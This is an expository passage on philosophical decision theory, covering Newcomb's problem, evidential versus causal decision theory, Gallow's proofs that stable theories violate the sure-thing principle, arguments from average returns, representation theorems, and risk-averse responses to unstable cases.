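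Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson have tried to keep both two-boxing and the sensible answer to the arm bet. They propose that the agent ignore any outcome that she is certain an act could produce only by breaking the laws of nature. Raising her arm and winning $10 would break them, and so would keeping it down and losing $10. She is left comparing a loss of $1 for raising it with a gain of $1 for keeping it down. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the proposal can preserve two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. It has trouble with an agent who is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction. For her, taking one box and finding it empty would break the laws, and so would taking both and getting $1,001,000. If she ignores those outcomes, she compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,000 for both.

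Kment's own objection adds a coin to the arm bet. The coin was tossed yesterday and had a 60% chance of landing tails. Raising the arm wins $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. Each act could win or lose without breaking any law, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule removes nothing, and on their theory, as on ordinary CDT, she should raise her arm. But if she raises it, P is false and she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance.

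## Gallow's proof that stable decision theories break the sure-thing principle

CDT's advice to an agent facing Bostrom's Metapredictor changed as she made up her mind. Gallow gives a simpler example in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*. A time traveller wants to save the library of Alexandria. She knows that one of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire, but not which one, and she can stop only one of them. She has read in history books that the library burned, and she knows there is only one timeline. So if she stops the left general, the right one must have had the orders, and she would have saved the library by stopping him instead. The same is true in reverse if she stops the right general.

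Under CDT, the value of stopping the left general rises with the probability that he has the orders, which equals the probability that she will stop the right one. If she is 70% sure that she will stop the right general, she should stop the left. But once she has decided to stop the left general, she should think that the right one has the orders, and stop him instead. Under EDT she is indifferent throughout, because the library burns whichever general she stops.

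Some choices have the opposite structure. Suppose someone must choose which of two embryos will develop into a person, and believes that only the well-being of actual people counts. Whichever she chooses, she will then be right to think she did better than if she had chosen the other. Under CDT, an act that was irrational while she leaned against it becomes rational once she does it.

In *Death in Damascus*, an old example of instability, a man must travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in the city where he predicted the man would go. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow supposes that Death is right about 90% of people who go to Damascus but only 60% of people who go to Aleppo. Let living be worth 10 and dying 0, and let *a* be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. Under CDT, Aleppo is then worth 9 − 5*a* and Damascus 1 + 5*a*, so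 he should go to Aleppo if *a* is below 4/5 and to Damascus if it is above. Under EDT, Aleppo is worth 4 and Damascus 1, regardless of *a*.

Gallow thinks that a permission that disappears once someone uses it was never a real permission. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, denies that shifting advice is a problem for CDT, because an agent can learn from her own deliberation, and new information often changes what someone should do. But it isn't clear where such deliberation should end. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, took a model of deliberation that makes EDT and CDT agree on Newcomb problems and applied it to unstable problems. On a plausible account of what the agent notices about her own inclinations, the model gave no resolute answer.

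### What a stable theory can use

Gallow considers decisions in which the outcome depends only on the act and on a state of the world that the act can't affect. His version of Newcomb's problem offers the agent $1,000, which she can take or refuse. A predictor has already paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if it expected her to refuse, and nothing if it expected her to take the money. Two tables describe the decision. One gives the value of each act in each state:

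| | Predictor expected "take" | Predictor expected "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Take | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The other gives the probability of each state on the supposition that she does each act:

| | If she takes | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected "take" | 80% | 20% |
| Predictor expected "refuse" | 20% | 80% |

A decision theory is *stable*, in Gallow's sense, if it produces a complete and transitive ranking of acts from these two tables alone. Neither table contains the probability that the agent will take the money, so a stable theory's ranking can't change with that probability. EDT is stable. CDT isn't, because in cases like Alexandria its ranking also depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act.

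Several philosophers have looked for a stable theory close to CDT. Gallow's sample version uses equilibria. An agent's probabilities for her own acts are in equilibrium if every act with a positive probability has the highest causal expected value, calculated with those same probabilities. In the only equilibrium at Alexandria, she has a 50% probability of stopping each general. The sample theory counts an act as rational if it has a positive probability in some equilibrium, so she may stop either general.

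### The principles and the assumptions

Gallow's version of the sure-thing principle applies only when the agent's choice has no effect on whether a proposition E is true. If acts A and B are equally rational on the supposition that E is false, she should rank them as she would on the supposition that E is true. For example, if someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight, no money will change hands if it does, so you can decide whether to bet by supposing that it won't.

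The weak version applies only if A and B would lead to the same outcome whenever E is false. The strong version also covers cases in which their outcomes differ but the theory ranks them equally. The proofs depend on the fact that neither version requires the choice to be evidentially independent of E.

Both proofs also use a restricted dominance principle. One act *uniformly dominates* another if, for some amount *x*, the first always pays more than *x* and the second always pays less. In Newcomb's problem, taking the $1,000 dominates refusing it but does not uniformly dominate it, because refusing can pay $1,000,000 and taking can pay as little as $1,000. One-boxers can therefore accept that uniformly dominated acts are irrational. Gallow's first assumption is the weaker claim that an act is irrational if *every* alternative uniformly dominates it.

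For the proof about the weak principle, Gallow makes the stronger assumption that the agent can ignore a hopeless act. If another act is rational when the hopeless act is available, it must still be rational when the hopeless act is removed. Unlike the first assumption, this one is incompatible with CDT, as his Three Doors case shows. Door P pays $100 and door X costs $100. Door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor expected the agent to choose X, and nothing otherwise. Under CDT she should choose Q if she is more than about 99% sure that she will choose X. But X is hopeless, and without it she would know that Q was empty and choose P. A causalist may doubt that a sensible agent could be 99% sure of throwing away $100, but if she were, under CDT she should still choose a door that pays nothing if she chooses it.

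The remaining assumption, Risk Neutrality, allows us to replace uncertain payoffs with their averages. In the $1,000 example, combining the two tables gives:

| | If she takes | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of taking | $201,000 | $801,000 |
| Average value of refusing | $200,000 | $800,000 |

The top right figure, for instance, is 0.2 × $1,000 + 0.8 × $1,001,000, which is what taking the money would be worth on average to someone who in fact refuses it. EDT favours refusing because the bottom right figure, $800,000, is higher than the top left, $201,000. CDT favours taking because taking is worth $1,000 more in each column.

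Now imagine that the predictor is perfect and has put money in two boxes. If it expected her to choose the "take" box, that box contains $201,000 and the "refuse" box contains $200,000. If it expected her to choose the "refuse" box, the "take" box contains $801,000 and the "refuse" box contains $800,000. If the agent is neither averse to risk nor attracted to it, Risk Neutrality requires a stable theory to rank the acts here as it does in the original decision.

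### Why columns can be stretched and shifted

So a stable theory's ranking of a risk-neutral agent's options depends only on the table of averages. If two decisions have the same table, the theory ranks the options in both as it does in the perfect-predictor decision with that table, so the two rankings match.

The next step uses the weak sure-thing principle. Suppose that the organisers of the $1,000 game may have cancelled it, in which case the agent gets nothing whatever she does. Her choice can't affect whether they cancelled, but it is evidence about it. Cancellation is 80% likely if she refuses and impossible if she takes. If the game goes ahead, everything is as before. The figures in the "refuse" column therefore fall to $160,200 and $160,000, a fifth of what they were. But taking and refusing pay the same if the game is off, so by the weak principle she must still rank them as she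 would if she knew it was on, despite the smaller figures.

The same argument works for any column and for factors other than 80%. If a state in which every act yields β has probability 1 − α given one act and probability zero given the others, each entry *x* in that act's column becomes α*x* + (1 − α)β. Setting β to zero multiplies the column by α, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Running the argument backwards divides the column by α, so we can multiply it by any positive number. We can add an amount *b* by setting α to 1/2 and β to *b*, which gives (*x* + *b*)/2, and then doubling the result. Gallow's proof generalises an unpublished argument that he credits to Brian Weatherson.

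A theory that satisfies these assumptions therefore can't compare figures in different columns, but EDT does. In the cancelled-game example, refusing is worth $160,000 under EDT and taking is worth $201,000, so the agent should take the money. If she knew the game was on, she should refuse it. EDT thus violates even the weak principle.

We can also subtract $600,000 from the "refuse" column of the original table. Taking is then worth $201,000 in both columns and refusing is worth $200,000, so taking uniformly dominates refusing. Any stable theory that satisfies the weak principle, Risk Neutrality and the first dominance assumption must therefore favour taking the $1,000. One-boxers have to reject one of these conditions. Gallow's proofs create a problem for two-boxers too, but each needs one stronger assumption. One uses the strong sure-thing principle instead of the weak one, and the other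 requires that the agent can ignore a hopeless act.

### The proof for the strong principle

Gallow's first proof uses a decision that fits an agent who is unsure whether any predictor acted. Someone has put $100 in one of two boxes, A and B. There is a 10% chance that no predictor was involved and the money is in A. Otherwise, a perfect predictor put it in the box it expected the agent not to choose. Her choice is no evidence about whether there was a predictor. (Gallow's version has general probabilities and a prize of one unit.)

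1. If there was no predictor, A pays $100 and B pays nothing. By the first dominance assumption, A is more rational.
2. If there was a predictor, each box would be empty if she chose it and the other would hold $100. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the table of averages unchanged. Because only this table matters and the ranking is complete, A and B are equally rational.
3. By the strong sure-thing principle, A is more rational when she doesn't know whether there was a predictor.

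The tables for the last two steps are:

| | If she chooses A | If she chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A, knowing there was a predictor | $0 | $100 |
| B, knowing there was a predictor | $100 | $0 |
| A, not knowing | $10 | $100 |
| B, not knowing | $90 | $0 |

Subtracting $10 from each figure in the "chooses A" column of the bottom two rows, then multiplying that column by 1.25, gives the top two rows. Stretching and shifting a column doesn't change the ranking, so A must be more rational than B in the top two rows as well. But this contradicts the symmetry, which showed that they were equally rational. The same argument works whenever the chance that there was no predictor is above zero and below 50%.

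The equilibrium theory fails to rank A above B for the agent who doesn't know. If *a* is her probability of choosing A, then A is worth $100 − $90*a* and B is worth $90*a*. The only equilibrium is at *a* = 5/9, where both acts have a positive probability, so the theory counts both as rational. Yet A would be better than B if there had been no predictor and equally good if there had been one. Brian Skyrms and James Joyce have similar theories in which the advice depends on the agent's initial probabilities for her acts. These theories aren't stable in Gallow's sense, but he says they violate the strong principle too.

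### The proof for the weak principle

Gallow's second proof shows that a defender of stability cannot give up just the strong principle and keep the weak one. It uses three boxes, A, B and C, arranged in a circle, with $60 in one of them. Whichever box the agent chooses, the money has a 1/3 chance of being in that box, a 1/2 chance of being in the next one round the circle, and a 1/6 chance of being in the third.

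The boxes all stand in the same relation to each other, so a stable theory has to rank them equally. If the money is in C, then A and B both pay nothing. By the weak principle, A and B must also be equally rational on the supposition that the money isn't in C. On that supposition, the average values are:

| | If she chooses A | If she chooses B | If she chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $24 | $20 | $45 |
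| B | $36 | $40 | $15 |
| C | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Risk Neutrality lets us treat these figures as certain payments arranged by a perfect predictor. C then always pays nothing, while A pays at least $20 and B at least $15, so both uniformly dominate C, which is therefore irrational. Since A and B tie, both are rational. They must remain rational when we remove C, because we assumed that the agent can ignore a hopeless act. Removing C leaves only the first two columns, in which A never pays more than $24 and B never pays less than $36. B uniformly dominates A, so A is irrational, which contradicts the tie.

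A follower of CDT can object to removing C. If the agent thinks she might choose C, the $45 in the last column is a reason to prefer A, and removing C takes away that reason, as it did in Three Doors.

### Giving up stability or the sure-thing principle

The theorem makes some kinds of uncertainty about the predictor much harder to handle. Suppose that in Death in Damascus, Death may have been delayed, in which case the man will live wherever he goes. His choice can't cause the delay, but a delay is 90% likely if he goes to Damascus and impossible if he goes to Aleppo. Without a delay, Death is as accurate as before.

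An EDT agent can't ignore the delay, even though both acts would turn out equally well if there was one. If he knew there was no delay, he would go to Aleppo, because it would be worth 4 and Damascus only 1. When he isn't sure, Damascus is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, so he goes there.

Gallow's own revision of CDT gives the same two verdicts for a different reason. When there are two options, his theory compares how much each would improve on the other if the agent chose it. If there is no delay, someone who goes to Aleppo does 2 worse on average than he would have done in Damascus, and someone who goes to Damascus does 8 worse than he would have done in Aleppo. Aleppo is the better choice because its shortfall is smaller. When the man is unsure about the delay, the shortfall for Damascus falls from 8 to 0.8, and Damascus becomes the better choice.

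CDT satisfies the principle here because supposing that there was no delay also gives the man evidence about what he will do. If he starts out equally likely to go to either city, CDT favours Damascus. If he supposes that there was no delay, he should become about 91% sure that he will go to Aleppo, where Death probably expects him, and CDT still favours Damascus. A stable theory can't reflect this change, because it doesn't use his probabilities for his own acts. The drawback is that CDT's advice reverses if he becomes confident that he will go to Damascus. Gallow argues in *Escaping the Cycle* that CDT can also lead agents into exploitable patterns of choice.

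An evidentialist can answer that Gallow's principle has the wrong proviso. The argument for stretching and shifting columns relies on an event that the choice is evidence about, such as the cancelled game or Death's delay. If we restrict the principle to events that are causally and evidentially independent of the choice, EDT satisfies it, as the theorem about known setups showed. Gallow's own theory also satisfies it when there are only two options. The equilibrium theory doesn't, because the agent's choice between the $100 boxes was not evidence about whether there was a predictor.

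For causalists who want stability, the restriction is harder to justify. Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory*, which Gallow lists among the stable alternatives, treats two-boxing as worth preserving. A two-boxer who restricts the sure-thing principle needs to explain why a correlation between her act and the setup matters for that principle but not in Newcomb's problem. Gallow's theory offers an explanation, which is that an agent should disregard news about how good the world already is, but not news about how much good her act would do.

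### Testing the premises

PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists no works citing Gallow's 2023 paper. Such records miss many citations, but few published works seem to have tested the proof's premises.

Risk Neutrality needs the most scrutiny. Gallow defends it on the grounds that risk-neutral people are indifferent between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. Rationality may permit other attitudes to risk, but the proofs only need a theory to have advice for risk-neutral people. However, Gallow's example involves ordinary lotteries, and the assumption extends the same indifference to acts whose payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's own choice. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates the question of how to score possible outcomes with given probabilities from the question of which probabilities to use for each act. Risk neutrality answers only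 the first question.

Even so, Gallow's assumption, Risk Neutrality, is weaker than version 2 of the transfer principle. Under version 2, the choice depends only on what each act would pay supposing the agent does it. Risk Neutrality also lets a theory use what the act would have paid if she had done something else. Both EDT and CDT satisfy Risk Neutrality, so assuming it doesn't rule out either theory.

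It does rule out theories on which more than averages matters. Suppose that, if the agent chooses A, there is a 60% chance that A pays nothing and B would have paid $10, and a 40% chance that A pays $15 and B would have paid nothing. Each act is worth $6 on average. Replacing each act's payoffs with a certain $6 removes the 60% chance that she has chosen the worse option. Gallow could reply that, if the agent dislikes regret, the values of the outcomes should already include it. This is a good reply if regret matters as an unpleasant feeling, but not if a theory treats the chance of having chosen the worse option as a reason in itself.

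The first proof would fail without Risk Neutrality, as a crude rule shows. The rule adds up each act's payoffs across all the states the agent thinks possible and favours the act with the larger total. It is stable, since it ignores how likely she is to choose any act. It never favours a uniformly dominated act. It also satisfies the strong sure-thing principle, because if two acts have equal totals in the states where E is false, any difference between their overall totals comes from the states where E is true. Nobody should follow this rule, since it ignores probabilities and its advice can change if we describe one state as two, so a defender of stability who rejects Risk Neutrality would need a much better rule.

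Risk aversion may also weaken the case for stability. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that a risk-averse version of CDT sometimes recommends the safe option in unstable cases where Spencer and Wells thought CDT had to recommend a gamble.

The requirement of a complete ranking also matters. Some philosophers think two options can be incomparable, with neither at least as rational as the other. Gallow suggests they can read "at least as rational as" as "not less rational than", and he says this relation will be complete and transitive. It is complete, but it needn't be transitive. Suppose a career in music is incomparable both with a career in law and with the same career in law plus $1,000. Then law is not less rational than music, and music is not less rational than law plus $1,000, but law is less rational than law plus $1,000.

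If incomparability is possible, the first proof fails at the symmetrical boxes, because they might be incomparable rather than equally rational, and the strong principle wouldn't then apply to them. The second proof still works if we count an act as rational whenever no alternative is better. Whether A and B are tied or incomparable, neither is better than the other on the supposition that the $60 isn't in C. Both are therefore rational while C is available, but A becomes irrational once C is removed.

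## Whether taking a box amounts to choosing a lottery

Version 2 of the transfer principle treats each act as if it were a lottery ticket. It is stronger than Gallow's Risk Neutrality. Erica, the one-boxer in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, thinks of her choice this way. After facing a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she tells a two-boxer that one-boxing was "clearly the better bet".

Her argument needs three premises:

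1. If the agent takes one box, she has a 90% chance of $1,000,000 and a 10% chance of nothing. If she takes both, she has a 10% chance of $1,001,000 and a 90% chance of $1,000.
2. Offered two lottery tickets with these prizes at these odds, she would prefer the first.
3. An act is exactly as good as a ticket with the same prizes at the same odds.

It follows that she should take one box. Premise 2 is safe, since the first ticket pays $900,000 on average and the second $101,000. Only someone extremely averse to risk would choose the second.

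Jeffrey, in *Decision*, traces Premise 3 to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who treated choosing an option as adopting a probability distribution over states of nature. They assumed that the agent cares only about which state she ends up in, not how she got there. Jeffrey points out that this assumption is less restrictive than it looks. If someone would rather earn $1,000 than steal it, we can count "$1,000 earned" and "$1,000 stolen" as different states.

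In the theory that Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, an option is a proposition that the agent can make true. The distribution she adopts by making A true is P(– | A), her existing probabilities conditional on A. The value of A, which Jeffrey calls its desirability, is the utility she expects given A:

des A = E(u | A)

This is EDT's formula. Premise 3 needs no separate defence in this framework, because an option's value depends only on the distribution that goes with it.

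### Two lotteries for each act

A ticket's odds don't depend on who picks it. Suppose a ticket wins if the next ball drawn from an urn is red, and 90% of the balls are red. Choosing the ticket doesn't affect which ball is drawn and isn't evidence about it, so the only probability of winning to consider is 90%.

An act in Newcomb's problem has two candidate distributions. One gives the probability of each prize on learning that the agent does the act, and the other gives the probability that the act would bring her that prize. As before, let *p* be her probability that the opaque box is full:

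| | Conditional on the act | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 90% chance of $1,000,000, otherwise $0 | *p* chance of $1,000,000, otherwise $0 |
| Both boxes | 10% chance of $1,001,000, otherwise $1,000 | *p* chance of $1,001,000, otherwise $1,000 |

Since *p* rises with her confidence that she will take one box, the causal lottery for one-boxing matches Erica's first ticket only if she is certain that she will take one box, and the causal lottery for two-boxing matches the second ticket only if she is certain that she will take both. She can't be certain of both, so from a causal point of view she never has a choice between Erica's two tickets. If she is certain that she will take one box, she is choosing between a 90% chance of $1,000,000 and a 90% chance of $1,001,000 with $1,000 otherwise.

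A causalist can therefore reject premise 1 and accept premise 3, provided that "odds" means causal odds. An evidentialist uses conditional odds throughout and accepts both premises. No reading makes all the premises acceptable to both sides. Version 2 uses conditional odds. If it used causal odds instead, CDT agents would satisfy it and one-boxers would violate it.

The two kinds of lottery become more alike as the agent becomes less sure that a predictor was involved. In the example of the forecaster and the coin, EDT and CDT give the same advice once the chance that the forecaster acted falls below 1/800, so it no longer matters which lotteries she uses.

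### Whether the odds hold still

Some evidentialists, notably Ellery Eells, extend the tickle defence to Newcomb's problem. They hold that the two kinds of lottery coincide for a rational agent who knows her own beliefs and desires, even when she is sure there was a predictor. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, answers with a version of the prisoner's dilemma due to Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners think alike, so each one's choice is evidence about the other's. Each may also slip, meaning to confess but staying silent or the reverse, and their slips tend to match. A prisoner can't tell from her motives whether she will slip, however well she knows them. Her silence would therefore still be evidence that the other stays silent, and EDT can favour silence where CDT favours confessing.

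Eells and Elliott Sober replied that decision theory is less appropriate the more an act depends on such slips. Armendt answers that it remains appropriate as long as slips don't make the act inevitable. This seems right, since someone who often mistypes still has to decide what to type.

Jeffrey concluded, more radically, that Newcomb problems aren't really decision problems. As someone deliberates, the probability that she will do each act changes, but in an ordinary decision the probability of each result *given* each act stays the same, just as a lottery ticket's odds do. In a Newcomb problem, a hidden cause influences both the act and the result, and the probabilities given that cause are the ones that stay the same.

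Jeffrey's example resembles the smoking lesion, with a gene in place of the lesion. The statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously the possibility of such a gene in the 1950s. Suppose that 90% of smokers with the bad version of the gene continue smoking and 20% get cancer, while 50% of those with the good version continue and 1% get cancer. A smoker who thinks she has a 30% chance of carrying the bad version should put her risk of cancer at 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits. If she learned which version she had, her risk would be 20% with the bad version or 1% with the good one, whether she continued or quit.

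Jeffrey models Newcomb's problem in a similar way. The agent and the predictor each draw a slip from the same urn, in which some slips say "one box" and the rest say "both". At first the agent thinks every proportion equally likely. The predictor is then right two thirds of the time about either choice, so under EDT one-boxing is worth about $667,000 and two-boxing about $334,000. As she deliberates, she becomes increasingly convinced that nearly all the slips say "both". Eventually the probability of a full box is 0.2% if she takes one box and 0.1% if she takes both, and each act is worth $2,000. If she becomes any surer, under EDT she should take both. She should also take both if she instead becomes convinced that nearly all the slips say "one box".

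On Jeffrey's view, then, the argument for one-boxing depends on the assumption that the predictor's accuracy stays the same throughout deliberation. Jeffrey also complains that Newcomb problems specify too much. If the predictor correctly predicts 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and 90% of full boxes go to one-boxers, then the agent must be exactly 50% likely to take one box, which leaves no room for her to make up her mind.

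The second complaint doesn't affect the standard problem, which gives only the predictor's accuracy about each choice. Whether the first applies depends on the setup. If the agent can discover by introspection whatever the predictor relied on, her choice will gradually stop being evidence about the box, as in the urn model. But a predictor with a brain scanner might rely on something she can't detect, and might be right about 90% of people who have firmly made up their minds. Then the conditional odds would stay fixed, although the causal odds would still differ from them.

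### The argument from average returns

One-boxers usually support premise 3 by pointing to results. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, states the argument like this:

- (A1) In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is the only option that maximises expected return.
- (A2) Choosing an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return.
- (A3) Therefore one-boxing is the only rational option.

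Wells objects that A2 begs the question. An option's expected return is its evidential expected utility, so accepting A2 means accepting EDT, which causalists reject.

Evidentialists answer that they rely on something more basic than their own theory. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, emphasise that people can know in advance which acts have the better return. According to Weatherson (2024) in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, they argue that everyone can see that one-boxers do better on average, so CDT commits people to an option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed has added that causalists can counter this evidence only with the intuition that it matters how things would have gone if the agent had acted differently.

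Schwarz replies in *Why ain'cha rich?* that evidentialists also have only an intuition to rely on. Their intuition is that it matters how things *will* go if the agent acts differently, and they give up a guaranteed $1,000 because of it. Schwarz thinks the dispute is about whom to compare. Ahmed compares people who have the same information when they choose, and among them one-boxers do better. Schwarz compares people who face the same facts outside their control, including the contents of the box, and among them two-boxers get $1,000 more. Schwarz admits to having no neutral argument for this comparison but says Ahmed has none for the other.

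Wells offers one-boxers a better version of the argument, that EDT's followers are richer, and the best explanation is that EDT gives good advice, but rejects it too, using a case called Bluecomb. An observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer because of eye colour and would have been richer still by taking both boxes. Wells argues that if a predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are likewise richer because of what the scan shows, and their decisions are no better than Blue's.

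Bluecomb proves that the richer person can be the less rational one. It is less convincing as a parallel to Newcomb's problem, because people in Bluecomb know the colour of their eyes. As Wells acknowledges, their choice therefore gives them no evidence about the box, so EDT also recommends taking both. An evidentialist can say that one-boxing is reasonable in Newcomb's problem precisely because the agent lacks such knowledge.

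Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues against the claim that two-boxers never had an opportunity to get the million. The argument starts with a kind of example Harry Frankfurt made famous. A neurosurgeon named Black has put a chip in Jones's brain. A certain brain pattern always occurs before Jones decides to vote for McCain, and if the chip detects it, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. In fact, Jones votes for Obama unprompted and Black does nothing. Many philosophers think Jones still had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

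Ahmed then changes the stakes. Jones can press "O", which pays $1,000, or "M", which pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that always comes before pressing "M", Black arranges for either button to pay an extra $1,000,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing "M" corresponds to one-boxing. Ahmed argues that if Black denied Jones the opportunity to vote for McCain, Black also denies Jones the opportunity to press "M" without getting the million. Since Jones does have the opportunity to press "M", Ahmed concludes that Jones has the opportunity to get the million. The argument works only for people who accept the usual verdict about the voter. Someone could also object that, if the pattern hasn't occurred, Jones has no opportunity to press "M" either, at least for the next few seconds.

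Average returns also sometimes favour CDT. In a case from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. Whichever prediction she hears, EDT favours the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents on average, while a CDT agent always bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents on average. Ahmed and Price reply that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong population of acts. Ahmed thinks we should compare people who have heard the same prediction, among whom those who bet on the Red Sox do better.

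Weatherson gives an example that avoids some of these replies. An agent sees how a fair coin landed and says "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted her strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. An EDT agent says "up" for heads and "down" for tails, which gives the coin away, and she averages 42 units of utility. A follower of Gallow's theory says "up" either way, so the demon can only guess, and she averages 127. Most of that comes from a prize of 400 if the coin landed heads and the demon guesses tails. If we cut this prize to less than 60, the EDT agent does better on average. But the two theories disagree only about what to say after tails, when that prize is no longer available. Average returns can therefore favour one theory over another because of a prize that has nothing to do with the choice they disagree about. (Wells has a further case in which EDT agents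 end up poorer, though Ahmed disputes it in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*.)

### What the representation theorems prove

A *representation theorem* might settle which lottery belongs to an act if results can't. Such a theorem proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, for some assignment of probabilities and utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's is the simplest. Joyce (2009), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, holds that no decision theory is complete without one.

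Savage's theorem gives each state of the world a single probability, which applies whatever the agent does. It therefore presupposes states that are independent of her acts. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the danger with a student who takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states and is delighted to find that not studying is the dominant option. In Newcomb's problem there are two ways to choose the states:

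| States | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box is full / box is empty | $1,000,000 / $0 | $1,001,000 / $1,000 |
| Predictor is right / predictor is wrong | $1,000,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,001,000 |

The agent can't affect whether the box is full, but her choice is evidence about it. Her choice is not evidence about whether the predictor is right, since the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever option she takes. But because the prediction has already been made, her choice determines whether it was correct. Under Savage's formula, taking both boxes has the higher expected utility if the states are "full" and "empty", and taking one box does if they are "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", but his theorem doesn't specify which pair of states to use.

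Bolker and Jeffrey's theorem avoids this choice by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, all of which the agent ranks. Most of its axioms resemble ones already mentioned, such as transitivity and continuity. Another, averaging, requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when the two are incompatible. The unusual axiom is *impartiality*:

- Suppose A and B are incompatible and the agent ranks them equally.
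- Suppose there is some C, incompatible with both and ranked above or below them, such that she ranks "A or C" equally with "B or C".
- Then for every D that is incompatible with both, she ranks "A or D" equally with "B or D".

The comparison with C tests whether A and B are equally probable. Suppose A and B are each worth 10 and C is worth 0. "A or C" is worth 5 if A is as probable as C, but 3.3 if A is half as probable. So if "A or C" and "B or C" are worth the same, A and B must have the same probability, and replacing C with any other proposition should give the same result.

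Anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks propositions as EDT does, for some probabilities and utilities. Armendt reasoned that a two-boxer with the usual beliefs about Newcomb's problem must therefore violate at least one of them, and showed that she violates impartiality. The proof adds an unlikely windfall of $1,000, which has nothing to do with the boxes or the prediction. To put numbers on it, suppose that the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, that the predictor is right 90% of the time, and that the windfall has a 1% chance. Consider four propositions:

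- A: the predictor expected one box, she takes both, and there is no windfall ($1,001,000).
- B: the predictor expected one box, she takes one, and the windfall arrives ($1,001,000).
- C: the predictor expected both boxes.
- D: the predictor expected one box, she takes one, and there is no windfall ($1,000,000).

A and B are equally good, and C is much worse. Armendt sees no reason to doubt that a two-boxer will rank "A or C" equally with "B or C". Skyrms's version of CDT explains why. It fixes the probability of each prediction at 50% and evaluates each disjunction given each prediction, which gives both disjunctions a value of $500,955.

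By impartiality, she should also rank "A or D" and "B or D" equally. But "A or D" means that the predictor expected one box and there is no windfall. She then has a 10% chance of taking the extra $1,000 from the transparent box, so "A or D" is worth $1,000,100. "B or D" means that the predictor expected one box and she takes one. That leaves only the 1% chance of the windfall, so "B or D" is worth $1,000,010. She therefore prefers "A or D", which violates the axiom.

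An EDT agent with the same beliefs doesn't, because the first tie doesn't arise for her. A is eleven times as probable as B, so she values the news "A or C" at about $91,000 and the news "B or C" at less than $10,000.

Armendt concludes that Bolker and Jeffrey's axioms describe how a rational person ranks pieces of news, not how they rank acts. A one-boxer could use the same proof to argue that two-boxers are irrational, but would first need a reason to think that impartiality applies to choices as well as news. The two-boxer's half of the argument is also open to question, because it is unclear what it means to prefer "A or C" as an *action* when the agent can't bring C about.

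Causalists have theorems of their own. Armendt's dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory*, derives Skyrms's causal formula from a theory of Peter Fishburn's, using an account of preferences conditional on a supposition. Joyce's theorem adds axioms about which propositions the agent finds more probable, and covers both EDT and CDT. It yields EDT if supposing an act is like learning that she does it, and CDT if it is like imagining that she brings it about. Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, show how to infer an agent's causal beliefs from her preferences over interventions in a causal model. So each side can derive its formula from conditions on preference, and the disagreement about which lottery goes with an act becomes a disagreement about which conditions are right.

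### Risk aversion and the safe option

How to rank lotteries is a separate question from which lottery an act provides. In one difficult case, though, a causalist can use an answer to the first question to avoid an unwelcome verdict. This is Spencer and Wells's case of the agent who can take box A, box B or an envelope holding $40. The amount each choice pays depends on what the predictor expected:

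| | Expected A | Expected B | Expected the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope. EDT also recommends it, since taking a box has an expected value of only $7.50 if the predictor is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly. But CDT never recommends the envelope to someone who is risk-neutral. The two boxes always hold $100 between them, so whatever she believes about the prediction, at least one of them has an expected value of $50 or more.

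Solomon replies that the envelope is attractive because of aversion to risk, and supports this with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. In Buchak's theory, we value an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. This gives ordinary expected utility if *r*(*p*) = *p*, but if *r*(*p*) = *p*², good outcomes count for less unless they are certain.

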